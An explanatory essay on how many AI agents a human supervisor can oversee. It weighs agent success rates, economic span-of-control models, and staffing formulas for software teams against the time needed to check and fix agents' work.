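Companies can count finished work more easily than they can count agents, but the amount of work is a poor measure of a supervisor's span of control. Suppose a company's developers use AI to complete twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and the share later reverted does not rise. The company could tell little from this about how many agents each developer supervises.

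Each developer would then be responsible for twice as many changes, but we still wouldn't know how many agents each one directed. A developer who went from five pull requests a week to ten might have used one fast agent all day or five agents for an afternoon.

The share of reverted changes would also be a rather coarse measure of quality, because developers can fix a faulty change with a later one instead of reverting it. Some developers might also have divided their work into smaller pull requests. And we couldn't tell from a total that mixes routine and custom changes whether the routine ones allowed a wider span.

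The best evidence on what agents can do in bespoke work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. That figure is more than a year old, so it is a starting point rather than a measure of current agents.

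An invented example shows how a higher success rate might affect a supervisor. Suppose it takes an hour to check a finished project and another five hours to put right one that isn't good enough. The average project then takes up

1 + 5 × (1 − success rate)

hours of the supervisor's time.

| Success rate | Supervisor's hours per project | Projects per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.9 | 1.4 |
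| 40% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.25 | 6.4 |

On these assumptions, a supervisor could handle only about one and a half times as many projects if the success rate rose sixteenfold, from 2.5 to 40 percent. A rise from 40 to 95 percent would bring a much larger gain, because it would eliminate most of the repairs. After that, the hour spent on checking would limit how many projects a supervisor could handle.

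The index doesn't measure how much time supervisors need, and a failed project may need only a short correction or be completely useless. It also includes no routine work for comparison. The 2025 result shows why people could not then leave bespoke projects to agents unchecked, but it doesn't show how many agents one person could supervise.

### Whether better agents will widen the span

Two economic models suggest that spans will not widen steadily as agents improve. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, divides the time a manager spends on each subordinate into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and a part that remains because some decisions still need a person. These are important choices between ways of continuing the work, when trying them all first is impractical. If they take up a fraction *f* of the manager's time per subordinate, the span can approach 1/*f*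 but never exceed it.

In Farach's example, which uses hypothetical numbers, a manager spends 30 percent of their time on each subordinate and so has a span of 3.3. If all of that time is routine and AI cuts it to an eleventh, the span rises to 37. If each subordinate still needs 6 percent of the manager's time for important decisions, the span rises only to 12, and further improvements in AI cannot raise it above 17.

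Bespoke work presumably leaves more such decisions to a person, so its limit should be lower. But custom work may be easier to supervise on a computer than in a factory. Agents can write three versions of a program for the client to compare, while a shipyard can't build three hulls for the same purpose. Farach notes that such cheap trials replace some of the judgment with computation.

The model concerns human managers and human workers. Farach warns that applying it to someone who supervises AI agents would require separately testing whether each extra agent takes up a fixed amount of time.

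*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's model to AI that makes mistakes. In one version, AI does the easiest tasks, and junior workers check all of its output, redo whatever is wrong and handle the remaining tasks. They refer the problems they can't solve to senior experts. The span of control is the number of junior workers per expert, so it doesn't include the AI.

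The model predicts that this span first narrows and then widens as AI takes on more tasks. At first, AI replaces some of the junior workers' labor while about the same number of problems still reach the experts, so there are fewer workers per expert. Later, the company hires workers who know more, partly because they must be able to check harder tasks. These workers refer fewer problems to the experts, so the company needs fewer experts.

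The size of these changes depends on the assumptions. With one set of costs that Xu and colleagues use as an illustration, and with the further assumption that AI gets one task in five wrong, the model gives these spans:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Junior workers per expert |
|---|---|
| None | 3.37 |
| 40% | 3.25 |
| 80% | 6.48 |

The initial narrowing is so small that a survey of real companies would probably miss it, while the later widening is substantial.

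The same assumptions are more useful for estimating how much work one person can oversee. Checking a task takes 40 percent as long as doing it by hand, and redoing a wrong one takes 80 percent as long. With one error in five, each AI task takes the supervisor an average of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the time needed to do it by hand. One person can therefore oversee about 1.8 tasks in the time needed to do one, however many agents produce them. A wider span would require quicker checks, fewer errors, or permission to leave some output unchecked.

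### The human-agent ratio

Microsoft's 2025 report proposes that companies track a "human-agent ratio", based on how many agents each role or task needs and how many people are needed to guide them. With too few agents per person, a company underuses both. With too many, people can't exercise proper judgment and may burn out. Microsoft concludes that the right ratio depends on the task.

This is reasonable advice, but it isn't a finding. Although the report draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, Shah points out that it gives neither a number nor a method for calculating one.

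Shah tries to fill that gap with a formula for software teams. It starts with the hours a team can spend on oversight, subtracts the time its members need to review each other's work, and divides the rest by the weekly hours that each agent requires. The guide gives these examples:

| | Product team | Platform team |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | New features for an important service | Routine upgrades |
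| Engineers | 8 | 6 |
| Share of time for oversight | 25% | 50% |
| Hours left for agents | 40 | 100 |
| Hours per agent | 12 | 7 |
| Agents the team can sustain | 3 | 14 |

The platform team has about six times as many agents per engineer, but this is not strong evidence that routine work allows wider spans, because Shah calls the figures illustrative and tells managers to replace them with their own measurements. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the platform team can spend twice as large a share of its time on oversight. If the product team could also spend half its time on oversight, it could sustain ten agents, and the platform team would have less than twice as many per engineer.

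Shah's assumed review times are no shorter per line for routine code than for new features. Shah allows 75 minutes for a product change of about 300 lines, or 15 seconds a line, and 15 minutes for an upgrade of about 50 lines, or 18 seconds a line. The upgrading agents need less review in total because they produce fewer lines each week. Augment Code sells a system for coordinating agents, so it has a commercial interest in how companies plan for them.

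*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) examines what managers believe AI would do in their companies. Its hypothesis is that companies attach more importance to human oversight when a task is complex than when it is standardized, since people can compare standardized work with a result they defined beforehand. Even a clear answer would not show how many agents a person can supervise.

Tomašev and colleagues treat the span of control for AI agents as an open question. They argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and that the number will depend on the goal and the domain. Critical work may justify close and expensive oversight, while routine work with less serious consequences can be overseen less closely. They also apply contingency theory directly, arguing that people can fix the checks in advance in a stable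 setting but should step in as problems arise when uncertainty is high.

These recommendations come from research on human organizations, and Tomašev and colleagues did not measure any spans for AI agents. But they do separate features of a task that the contrast between bespoke and routine work tends to combine. On their account, an agent doing routine work, such as sending a thousand standard payments, could need closer oversight than one doing bespoke work, such as drafting a unique letter, because a person can discard the draft but may be unable to recover some of the money.
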